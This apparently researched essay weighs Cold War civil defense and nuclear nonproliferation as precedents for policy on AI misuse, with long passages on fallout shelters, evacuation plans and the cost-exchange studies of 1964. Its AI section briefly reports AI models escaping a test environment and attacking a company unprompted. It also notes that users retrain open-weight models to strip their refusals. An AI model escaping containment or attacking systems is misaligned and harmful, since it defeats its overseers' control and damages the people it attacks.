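# Nuclear civil defense and nonproliferation as precedents for AI misuse strategy

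## What is being compared, and why do writers on AI compare it?

A government can try to keep a dangerous technology from attackers, or it can try to reduce the harm they do with it. During the Cold War, governments tried both against nuclear weapons. Civil defense covers non-military measures to protect a population from attack, such as shelters, warning and evacuation. Nonproliferation covers efforts to stop the weapons from spreading to more states or groups, chiefly by controlling the material needed to make a bomb. The United States and Britain let most of their civil defense lapse, while controls on nuclear material remain in force. Since at least 2015, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to nuclear history for guidance because AI presents a similar choice. People can use AI to help them attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and a government can spend money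 on keeping AI from attackers or on withstanding their attacks.

### What a nuclear explosion does

About half the energy of a bomb that bursts in the air goes into blast, a wave of pressure that brings down buildings and throws people and debris. Roughly a third leaves the fireball as heat and light, which burns exposed skin and starts fires within seconds. A large weapon can burn people farther away than it can bring down buildings. The rest of the energy is radiation. Prompt radiation, a burst of neutrons and gamma rays in the first minute, kills within a mile or so, though near a large weapon most people at that distance would die of blast or heat anyway. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains and comes down as fallout over the following hours and days, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind.

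The distance at which a nuclear blast does a given amount of damage rises with the cube root of the explosive yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful does the same damage only about ten times as far away. The dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after 49 hours it is near a hundredth of what it was after one hour. Someone close to the explosion has seconds to act, but someone twenty miles downwind may have most of an hour, and gains a great deal from a few days behind thick walls.

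A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split further atoms. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that a weapon requires, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant, today usually one that uses centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant must extract it from the spent fuel. Few states could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

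### War, proliferation and terrorism

Nuclear weapons present governments with three problems, and a measure that helps with one may be useless against another. The first is war between superpowers, in which the enemy already has the bombs. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 60,000 warheads, and controls on uranium could not have removed them. A government could deter an attack, negotiate limits on weapons, or try to reduce the damage from an attack that might have hit every large city at once.

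The spread of nuclear weapons to new states is slower. A state that wants its first bomb needs industrial plants and engineers, and building it usually takes years. In that time, other governments may notice and respond with bargaining, threats or sabotage. Once the state has the bomb, others can still threaten to retaliate against its territory and capital.

A terrorist group has no plants for making fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy the material or a finished weapon. It also has no territory to retaliate against, so the threat of retaliation may do little to deter it. But it would probably have only one bomb, and the rest of the country could help the city it struck. In a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new pathways to nuclear use as one risk from commercial technology, and proliferation and terrorism together as another.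 Grouping those two makes sense when the concern is fissile material, which new nuclear states and terrorists both need. It is less useful for thinking about the aftermath of an attack, because a state with an arsenal could do far more damage than a group with one bomb.

### AI misuse and open-weight models

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, gives a cyber example in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with little human involvement in the attack itself. Franco also recounts the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face,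 in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked the company by themselves. That break-in does not count as misuse because no person intended it.

In a biological case, someone with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen might ask a model why his attempts keep failing, as he might ask an experienced colleague. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, saw early signs that small groups could use AI to work toward pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. As of November 2025, they did not think AI yet enabled such groups to threaten a nation's survival.

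How much a developer can do about misuse depends on who holds the model's weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Users send their requests to a server, so the company can refuse requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts, although the attackers of 2025 had some success despite these measures. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A user can retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Franco names two Chinese examples, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and notes that a user can run them without any outside cloud company.

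### Restricting access and building resilience

Nuclear controls work by denying attackers what an attack requires. Proposals to restrict access to AI apply the same idea at several points. Governments can limit exports of the advanced chips that train and run large models. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes these limits as one of policymakers' main responses so far, along with urging developers to build safe systems. Developers can guard model weights against theft, train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who their users are. Franco proposes a tiered system in which the general public would have tools with a safe rating, while anyone in charge of the most hazardous capabilities would undergo a background investigation, psychological screening and continuous monitoring. Some sensitive tasks would need two people's approval, as launching a nuclear missile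 does. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 calls for only a voluntary 30-day government review before a company deploys a frontier model, one of the most capable models.

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out. Its advocates expect some attacks to get through. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and that AI's value to a country will depend on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents and misuse. Some proposed measures are digital, such as finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them or, in Nouri's proposal, using AI to defend against malicious use. Others resemble the civil defense measures of the 1950s. Franco recommends first-aid training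 for volunteers, local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, backup generators at home, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties while their computers are down. The June 2026 order pursues both strategies, since it also has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first.

### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons because of the scale of the possible harm. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives comparable stakes as one reason for its nuclear focus. Another is that people who work on AI already have intuitions about deterrence, so the comparison needs less explanation. The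 paper acknowledges that it prefers clarity to a precise fit. That is a fair reason to choose an illustration, but it gives no grounds for expecting a policy that worked for nuclear weapons to work for AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews this literature more systematically. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, and selected 43 works that draw on nuclear technology, its governance or the Cold War to advise on AI. She sorts them by the problem they address.

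Some writers study the years when the bomb was new or still only a theory. Toby Ord, for instance, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime bomb program, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of a long secret lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Although the plan failed, they conclude that a crisis can lead people to take radical ideas seriously for a few years.

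Works on international strategy borrow from deterrence and nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, propose keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stay out.

In one large group of works, writers ask whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Most stress the limits of this model, since the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and diffuse, fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. In the newest group, writers look at the domestic regulation of nuclear power, where an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and they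 recommend the same burden of proof for AI developers. Hatz finds this group the most optimistic.

The works that Hatz reviews acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. AI is intangible and develops at unprecedented speed. Private companies lead the work on it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Outsiders find it very hard to verify what a developer is doing, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The case for controlling chips looks most like the case for controlling uranium, but it too comes with reservations, because chips give off no radiation that an inspector could detect and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of trained weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply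 once their weights are out. The Bulletin article adds that nuclear programs divide into civil and military ones far more sharply than AI does.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. It provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings from approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, which seems right for those uses. But a claim that denial will work on AI because it worked on plutonium transfers a policy from one domain to the other, and Hatz accepts that such a claim depends on close similarity.

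In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that governance modeled on nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled. For AI that is just as risky but easy to get, he suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model more firmly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers. One of their objections is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its standing, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that treating AI as though it threatened the sudden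 destruction of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

Hatz's review of the lessons scholars draw from nuclear history for AI does not discuss civil defense. She mentions neither shelters nor evacuation, and her example search terms ("arms control", "IAEA", "atoms for peace", "nonproliferation") would favor works on control. Some of the 43 works she reviews may still touch on civil defense in passing, since a review of this kind reports only the main lessons of each.

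More recent writing on AI has begun to mention civil defense, though briefly. Generous and colleagues list bunkers and missile defense beside nonproliferation among the American responses to nuclear weapons, and describe a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against chemical or biological agents as "analogous to traditional civil defense". They are unsure that it would work, because governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize. They also write that preventing access to what AI can teach "seems impossible at the moment". Franco gives the American fallout shelters half a sentence, then turns to Sweden and Taiwan as better models. He does not ask why the American programs achieved so little, which anyone proposing a new one would want to know.

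### Timeline, 1945 to 2026

The lesson also depends on which part of the nuclear age a writer picks. Hatz observes that early works on AI tended to look to the 1940s, and more recent ones to the later inspections and treaties. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts between these periods, with Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953, after the United States had lost its monopoly on the bomb.

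| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August. |
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union opposes. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb. Britain revives its wartime civil defense service. |
| 1951 | The federal civil defense program begins in the United States. |
| 1953 | Eisenhower gives his "Atoms for Peace" speech. |
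| 1957 | The IAEA comes into being. |
| 1961 | President Kennedy starts a national fallout shelter program. |
| 1968 | Britain stands down its Civil Defence Corps. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opens for signature. |
| 1994 | Congress repeals most of the American civil defense law. |
| 2001 | Letters containing anthrax kill five people in the United States, and spending on biodefense rises steeply afterwards. |
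| 2023 | Leading figures in AI sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. |
| 2025 | Anthropic detects a state-sponsored group using Claude for cyberattacks. |
| 2026 | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary review of frontier models. |

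## How were shelters and evacuation meant to save lives?

American planners had two ways to protect people from a nuclear attack. They could shelter people behind heavy material to reduce their exposure to radiation, or evacuate them from likely targets before the bombs fell. The federal government switched between the two several times from 1951 to the late 1970s. New Soviet weapons forced the early changes, while the later ones had more to do with tight budgets and Soviet evacuation plans.

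### How a fallout shelter works

A fallout shelter protects people through the thickness of its material rather than its strength. Fallout settles on roofs and the ground like dust and gives off gamma rays, which heavy material absorbs. A shelter's protection factor is the radiation dose in the open divided by the dose inside, so people in a shelter with a factor of 10 receive a tenth of the outdoor dose. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives an average home basement a factor of 10. Twelve inches of concrete, 18 inches of earth or 50 inches of wood cuts gamma radiation to a tenth. A second layer of the same thickness cuts the remainder to a tenth again, so three feet of earth reduces the dose to a hundredth.

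The shelter also protects people while the fallout decays. If R is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is roughly R × t^(−1.2), so it drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. The total dose from the first hour to hour T is 5R × (1 − T^(−0.2)).

Suppose that fallout arrives one hour after an explosion, when the dose rate in the open is 500 rem an hour. (The rem measures biological damage from radiation.) Two days later, T is 49, and the formula gives a total dose of about 1,350 rem for someone who stayed outside. Someone who spent those two days in an ordinary basement with a protection factor of 10 would receive 135 rem. OTA estimates that 600 rem within a week kills nine people in ten, while 50 to 200 rem causes nausea and lowers resistance to disease but does not require medical treatment. The basement would therefore reduce an almost certainly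 fatal dose to one that causes a passing illness.

Most of the danger comes early. Someone who took six hours to reach the basement would already have absorbed a probably fatal dose, about 800 of the 1,350 rem. By the end of the second day the rate outside falls to about 5 rem an hour, but someone who then lived outdoors for five days would still absorb another 250 rem. People therefore had to reach shelter quickly and stay there for a few days where fallout was light and for more than a month where it was heaviest.

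Heavier fallout can also make a basement unsafe. In one OTA example, the dose outside reaches 4,000 rem in a week, so a family in the same basement receives 400 rem, close to the 450 that would kill half of those exposed. If the family piles 18 inches of dirt against the windows and exposed walls before the fallout arrives, the dose drops to 40 rem. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency (DCPA), which ran the federal program for most of the 1970s, liked to say that fallout protection was "as cheap as dirt". But a cubic yard of dirt weighs about 2,700 pounds, and few homes in the South and West had basements.

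The people inside also need water, food, sanitation and air. In a crowded, sealed room, heat, humidity and carbon dioxide build up and can eventually kill. Fallout shelters mainly offered protection to people some distance from the explosions, because they did little against blast. A one-megaton bomb that bursts in the air destroys typical houses more than four miles away, and a basement under a collapsed or burning house is a poor refuge. Engineers could build shelters that withstood blast, but these cost far more, and OTA thought that even a national policy of building them into new construction might take twenty years to protect the cities.

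### Evacuation and the Gaither report

The Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) began with shelters. According to *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1986), a history by a federal civil defense planner, the agency's first budget request was for $403 million, including $250 million to start finding, improving and building shelters in the cities most likely to be targets. Congress appropriated $31.75 million.

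After the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, and the release of some information about the American test of 1952, FCDA director Val Peterson decided that no city could survive an attack and that residents would have to leave. Evacuation made some sense while the Soviet Union depended on bombers, because they would arrive several hours after the first radar warning. People could drive a short distance out of town, and communities in the undamaged countryside would take them in and send help.

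Fallout undermined this reasoning almost at once. In March 1954 an American test called Bravo showed that a hydrogen bomb set off near the ground could spread lethal fallout over thousands of square miles. Evacuees might escape the blast area but then be caught in the open under radioactive dust. *The Effects of Nuclear War* points out that the towns that were supposed to help them would have to keep their own people under cover for several weeks. No one could predict which towns would be affected, because that depended on the wind.

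The Eisenhower administration continued to rely on evacuation through 1955. One plan called for trenches along the highways, which evacuees would cover with tarpaper when the warning came. The tarpaper would have kept fallout dust off them but stopped almost no gamma radiation. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists delays in dropping outdated ideas among the program's failings, and the highway trenches are a fair example. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. Such missiles would leave no time to evacuate a city after radar detected an attack.

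By then the FCDA had reversed itself and proposed a national shelter system costing $32 billion. In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed the Gaither committee, named after its first chairman, to study the proposal. The committee soon widened its inquiry to national security as a whole. Its top priorities were military measures, such as speeding up American missile programs and improving the bomber force, but it also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters. Its members found no other defense likely to save more lives for the same money, and thought shelters would prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war.

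Congress had appropriated an average of almost $65 million a year for civil defense in Eisenhower's first term, so the committee was asking for nearly 400 times that annual amount. Eisenhower rejected the shelter proposal because he wanted a balanced budget and, according to Blanchard, feared that a large program would spoil his attempts to ease tensions with the Soviet Union. A national plan issued soon afterwards left states and cities to create a shelter system, with advice from the federal government.

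### Kennedy's survey of public shelters

President Kennedy made a more modest case for shelters. He told Congress in May 1961 that civil defense could neither deter an attack nor promise protection from blast. But he argued that deterrence assumes leaders calculate rationally, and that shelters would be insurance in case a war started through madness, miscalculation or accident.

That summer's crisis over Berlin made Congress willing to pay. Kennedy asked for an additional $207.6 million, and for the first time since the Second World War Congress granted a civil defense request in full. His July speech on the crisis had left many people wondering whether to dig shelters in their backyards. The administration now turned to public shelters, mostly in existing structures. Surveyors would look for basements, tunnels and the inner parts of large buildings that had enough concrete or earth around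 them. Officials would then mark these places with signs and stock them with food, water and other supplies.

By November 1963 the surveyors had located 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as officials had expected, in a country of about 190 million people. Some of the rapid growth came from officials relaxing the requirements for shelters after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Owners had agreed to the use of 70 million of the spaces, but only 14 million, about one in eight of those located, held the supplies people would need to live there for days.

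A survey can identify only existing buildings, and most of these were in cities, where blast was a greater danger than fallout. To fill the gaps, Kennedy proposed in 1962 to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to include shelters for at least 50 people in their buildings, and to put shelters in federal buildings. The House passed the necessary bill in September 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in March 1964. Weeks earlier, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had told Congress that a fallout shelter program could save more lives per dollar than any further increase in strategic forces. The Pentagon's 1964 Damage Limiting study also examined this comparison.

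Kennedy's supplement of 1961 turned out to be the exception, as the requests and appropriations that Blanchard reports for the main years show.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951 | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| 1962 (supplement) | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
| 1963 | $695 million | About half the previous year's appropriation |
| 1964 | $346.9 million | $87.8 million in the House subcommittee's bill |
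| 1965 | $358 million | $105.2 million |
| 1969 | $77.3 million | $60.5 million |
| 1977 | $76 million | $87 million |

As funding shrank, the government began to put off preparations until a crisis. In 1966 a group of citizens wrote to President Johnson that relying on this was a dangerous illusion, because a president might find such steps too alarming or provocative to order in a fast-moving crisis. When DCPA took over the program in 1972, the Nixon administration wanted "dual-use" plans that would also help in floods and other peacetime disasters. The new agency decided that marking and stocking shelters did not fit this purpose and put off both until a future crisis.

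By then, surveyors had marked about 118,000 buildings as shelters and identified another 95,000 without marking them. By 1979 the United States had identified more than enough shelter spaces for its whole population, but the supplies from the early 1960s had passed their shelf life. People could not survive two weeks in a space without water. OTA reported that nobody considered the American program effective.

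### Crisis relocation

Evacuation returned in the 1970s in a new form called crisis relocation. City residents would leave during several days of rising tension, before any missiles were launched, and stay in rural "host" areas until the danger passed. In 1975 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told DCPA to start planning for it. He gave two reasons: an attack on American cities might appear imminent, and the president would need a way to respond if the Soviet Union, which reportedly had extensive evacuation plans, emptied its cities to intimidate the United States.

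The plans were also cheap, because most of the expense of an evacuation would come only if a president ordered one. By contrast, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that matching the Soviet civil defense program would cost about $3 billion a year. By 1977 planners were at work in nearly every state. They had to assign city residents to towns, choose the routes, and find buildings in those towns to serve as shelters. On arrival, evacuees would pile earth around these buildings or dig new shelters. In tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American families with tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours, though frozen or muddy ground would have made the work much harder.

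Host towns would also have to find food, medicine and sanitation for the new arrivals. This looked feasible in sparsely populated regions, but *The Effects of Nuclear War* expresses doubt that the corridors from Boston to Washington and from Sacramento to San Diego could be emptied, since tens of millions of people lived there and had few places to go. A president might also wait to order an evacuation until the Soviet Union had begun one, which would leave Americans less time than the Soviets. An evacuation might make war seem closer. If the missiles arrived while people were still on the road, more of them might die than if they had stayed at home.

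If everything worked, the gain would be very large. OTA collected government estimates of American deaths in the first 30 days after a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets:

| What people do | Defense Department study, 1977 | DCPA study, 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No civil defense measures | 155–165 million | 122 million |
| Use existing shelters near home | 110–145 million | 100 million |
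| Evacuate the cities | 40–55 million | 20 million |

Evacuation saves far more people than nearby shelters in both studies because it takes them away from the blast. DCPA's death estimates are lower partly because it assumed that only half the Soviet weapons would burst at ground level, which produces heavy fallout, while the Defense Department assumed that all of them would. Among evacuees, DCPA estimated 20 million deaths and the Defense Department 40 million or more. OTA attributes this gap mainly to different assumptions about how well evacuees would be sheltered from fallout, with DCPA, the agency responsible for the evacuation plans, assuming better shelter.

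In the 1980s members of Congress and other officials often said that with crisis relocation 80 percent of Americans would survive a nuclear war. The figure came from CRP-2B, a 1970s computer simulation in which 1,444 weapons totaling 6,559 megatons strike the United States after three to five days of tension. Charles F. Estes Jr., a Defense Department official, later explained that the planners had assumed from the start that 80 percent of the people in the target areas would leave and survive, so the figure was not a result of the simulation. They based their survival assumptions on an opinion survey of civil defense managers, academics and contractors.

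An appendix to OTA's report shows that survival depended on more than evacuation. One government calculation assumed that 80 percent of the people in risk areas left and improved their shelters as DCPA recommended, and that the Soviet Union aimed at people as well as at military and economic targets. In that case, 28 percent of the American population would have died. In another calculation, the same share of people left but had poorer protection from fallout, and 47 percent of the population died. Even with the cities evacuated, no calculation in which the Soviet Union aimed at people reached 80 percent survival. When it attacked only military and economic targets, between 57 and 90 percent of Americans survived if the cities had been evacuated, so 80 percent was possible, but only on favorable assumptions about the attack and the shelters. These figures exclude deaths after the first month,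 whether from injuries or because the economy could no longer supply the survivors.

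## Could defenses keep pace with a larger attack?

Estimates of the lives that shelters and evacuation would save were based on a Soviet attack of fixed size. But the Soviet Union could have answered an American defense by building more missiles, and the defense would have saved fewer people than its planners expected. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker adds. When the ratio is above one, an attacker can cancel a defense for less than the defense costs.

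In 1964 the Pentagon calculated this ratio for most of the defenses it could buy, in an analysis led by Air Force Brigadier General Glenn Kent. The first report, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), is dated January. Damage limitation is any measure, civil or military, that reduces the harm from an enemy nuclear attack. Kent's team compared shelters with missile defense (systems that try to destroy incoming missiles or warheads before they reach their targets), defenses against bombers, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch.

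### What each dollar saved

The main example is set in 1970, when the analysts expected the United States to have 210 million people. In this scenario, the Soviet Union fires 400 reliable five-megaton missiles at American cities and uses another 5,000 megatons on military targets. With no new civil defense program, 30 percent of Americans survive.

| Program | Total cost | Survivors | Cost of each added percentage point |
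| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing protection | $0 | 30% | |
| 70 million fallout shelter spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | $9 million |
| 230 million better fallout shelter spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | $410 million |
| The same, with blast shelters in the 22 largest metropolitan areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | $1.7 billion |
| The same, with blast shelters in the 100 largest | $22.4 billion | 60% | $3.1 billion |

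The last column is calculated from the other two. The study itself divides each program's total cost by its total gain, which gives an average of $750 million a point for the largest program. But a government deciding whether to extend a program needs to know the cost of the additional gain, and the last two points cost four times as much each.

Each percentage point of survival represents 2.1 million people. The first $70 million saves almost 17 million people at about $4 each, while the last $6.2 billion saves about 4 million at nearly $1,500 each. The survival figures are whole percentages, so the cost per person of the final step is approximate. The early savings were cheap because they relied on existing buildings, as Kennedy's survey did, since a dollar a space would not pay for new ones. Once everyone had good protection from fallout, most of the remaining deaths came from blast, and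 blast shelters cost far more.

### Missile defense and the attacker's reply

Nike-X, a missile defense the Army was developing, needed a $400 million radar installation in each defended area and interceptors at $1.25 million apiece. Kent's team assumed that each interceptor had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and that Soviet missiles aimed at defended cities would each carry ten extra objects to use up interceptors. A Soviet planner could instead attack other cities until the remaining targets were worth less than the missiles it would take to break through. Defending a few large cities would therefore have moved some of the damage to other cities.

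Even so, missile defense saved about as many lives per dollar as blast shelters, and the team preferred it because it also protected industry. But far more people died if the government spent its whole budget on missile defense than if it bought the full fallout shelter program first. The analysts ranked that program as the best first investment and included it in all their later calculations.

The next table adds missile defense to the fallout program. The last column shows the cost of each addition divided by the cost of the Soviet missiles that would cancel its effect, using the study's price of $25 million per reliable missile.

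| Defense | Total cost | Survivors of 400 missiles | Missiles needed to reduce survivors to half the population | Defender's added dollars per attacker's added dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 30% | 100 | |
| Full fallout shelters | $5.8 billion | 52% | 450 | 0.7 |
| Shelters and 15 defended areas | $15.1 billion | 58% | 620 | 2.2 |
| Shelters and 30 defended areas | $23.2 billion | 62% | 770 | 2.2 |
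| Shelters and 60 defended areas | $35.9 billion | 66% | 830 | 8.5 |

Fallout shelters favored the defender, since the Soviet Union would have had to spend $8.75 billion on 350 more missiles to offset a $5.8 billion program. Missile defense favored the attacker. The United States would have spent $9.3 billion to defend the first 15 areas, and the Soviet Union could have restored the original level of damage with 170 missiles costing $4.25 billion. The final ratio of 8.5 probably makes missile defense look worse than it was, because the team designed the defense for an attack of 400 missiles and this comparison assumes twice as many.

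For every $25 million missile the Soviet Union added, the United States would have had to spend $80 million on defense to keep 62 percent of its population alive, or $500 million to keep 82 percent alive.

The ratio fell to about 0.9 if the United States also bought missiles to destroy Soviet ones on the ground. This assumed that the Soviet Union kept three missiles at each launch site, where one American warhead might destroy them all. If the Soviet Union placed each missile at its own site, the ratio rose to between 1.8 and 3 for the same levels of survival. *Damage Limiting* made a good case for fallout shelters, but a much weaker one for trying to keep most of the country alive against an opponent who was willing to respond.

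### McNamara and assured destruction

McNamara had the armed services and the Office of Civil Defense extend the work. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) reported the results in September. A full fallout program, now priced at $5.2 billion, would save 20 to 30 percent of the population in a wide range of attacks. To keep 70 percent of its people alive with the best mix of defenses, the United States would have to spend $0.75 to $1.50 for every dollar the Soviet Union spent. Keeping 85 percent alive would require $1.20 to $2.20. The study concluded that the country could maintain "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost.

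Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the charts McNamara saw were gloomier, with a ratio of about two to one at 70 percent survival and perhaps six to one at 90 percent. Kent says the published ratios relied on the official exchange rate for the ruble, which made Soviet weapons look too expensive. But the September study states that it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers were selling them. Kent was writing 44 years later, and his higher ratios deserve some caution.

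By his account, McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He also expected critics of a plan for 70 percent survival to point to the more than 60 million people who would still die. He wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defenses, and thought such a treaty might lead to limits on offensive weapons.

An unfavorable ratio did not prove that the United States would lose. It was the richer country, and according to the September study, the ratios do not measure the strain on the two economies. The cost argument also applies much better to missile defense than to fallout shelters, which were cheaper than the missiles needed to offset their protection. Kent remembers the outcome as a retreat from damage limitation as a whole. He writes that damage limitation disappeared from the Pentagon's internal list of strategic objectives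 in 1964, although McNamara still discussed it publicly in 1965.

McNamara came to base American strategy on assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its first strike. By 1968 he took this to mean killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The cost-exchange ratio favored the United States. The September study estimated that a Soviet copy of Nike-X would cost $2 million for each object it shot down. A thousand pounds of American missile payload could consist of five small warheads, which would cost $10 million to stop. The United States could add another thousand pounds on new Polaris submarines for about $7 million. It could therefore maintain its threat by spending about 70 cents for each dollar the Soviet Union spent on defense.

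### Arms races and first strikes

If both governments insist on assured destruction, a defense on one side gives the other a reason to build more missiles. Both then spend more without becoming safer. McNamara made this argument in a September 1967 speech in San Francisco. In the same speech he announced Sentinel, a light missile defense against China, which Congress and the military had been pressing him to build.

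Even a suspected defense could draw a response. In the 1960s American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union might be building a missile defense near Tallinn, in Estonia, though the system turned out to be a defense against aircraft. Intelligence estimates of each interceptor's effectiveness ranged from 20 to 80 percent. American planners assigned 200 warheads to destroy the 40 suspected sites. Pentagon analysts called this number ridiculous, but Kent defended it with a worst-case calculation. He assumed that each site had 15 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and that the United States attacked with 1,000 warheads. About 520 would reach other targets if none were aimed at the sites, and about 694 would if 200 were.

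The stability objection to missile defense is that it could make striking first more attractive in a crisis, because a defense too weak to stop a full attack might still cope with the missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. The September study assumed in its main case that American missiles arrived while every Soviet land-based missile was still in its silo, and that only about 22 percent of the Soviet missiles' payload survived to hit back. In one calculation, in which the United States spends $54.5 billion on damage limitation against Soviet forces worth $49 billion, 80 percent of Americans survive if the United States strikes first, compared with 56 percent if the Soviet Union first fires everything at American cities. A Soviet planner who saw the United States buying such forces might suspect that it meant to attack, and might want to fire first in a crisis.

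This objection is weakest against fallout shelters alone, which cannot destroy a missile. It also assumes that an American president might start a war he expected to kill some 40 million Americans. That is hard to imagine in ordinary times, but a president who believed a Soviet attack was already coming might strike first to raise the expected survival rate from 56 percent to 80 percent.

### From the ABM Treaty to the Strategic Defense Initiative

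McNamara's idea of a treaty succeeded under President Nixon. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. Nixon had already replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a program to protect missile silos. Defending silos worried strategists less than defending cities because it protected the ability to retaliate. The United States completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976 after a few months.

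The competition in offensive weapons continued after the treaty. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let each side put more warheads on each missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the next decade. Missile defense had been one reason to add them, but evidently not the only one.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for defending the whole country, partly with weapons in space. Kent's analysts had studied an early version of this idea in 1964. Satellites circle the earth, so at any moment most are in the wrong place to attack rising missiles. In their September study, the analysts calculated that the United States would need 270 satellites to keep ten over the Soviet launch areas, at a cost of about $5 billion for five years. With three interceptors on each satellite, only 30 of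 the 810 would be within range. If the Soviet Union launched many missiles at once, and each interceptor had a 60 percent chance of success, those 30 would destroy 18 missiles. Each missile destroyed would cost the United States almost $280 million, more than ten times the price of a Soviet missile. The analysts left the system out of their recommended mix.

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions for deploying any new missile defense. It had to be able to survive a direct attack, and it had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding enough offensive weapons to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below one). The cost criterion was demanding but fair for a defense against the Soviet Union, because the Soviets could afford to respond. By 1993, the government had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic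 Defense Initiative without deploying a system.

### Smaller attacks and Golden Dome

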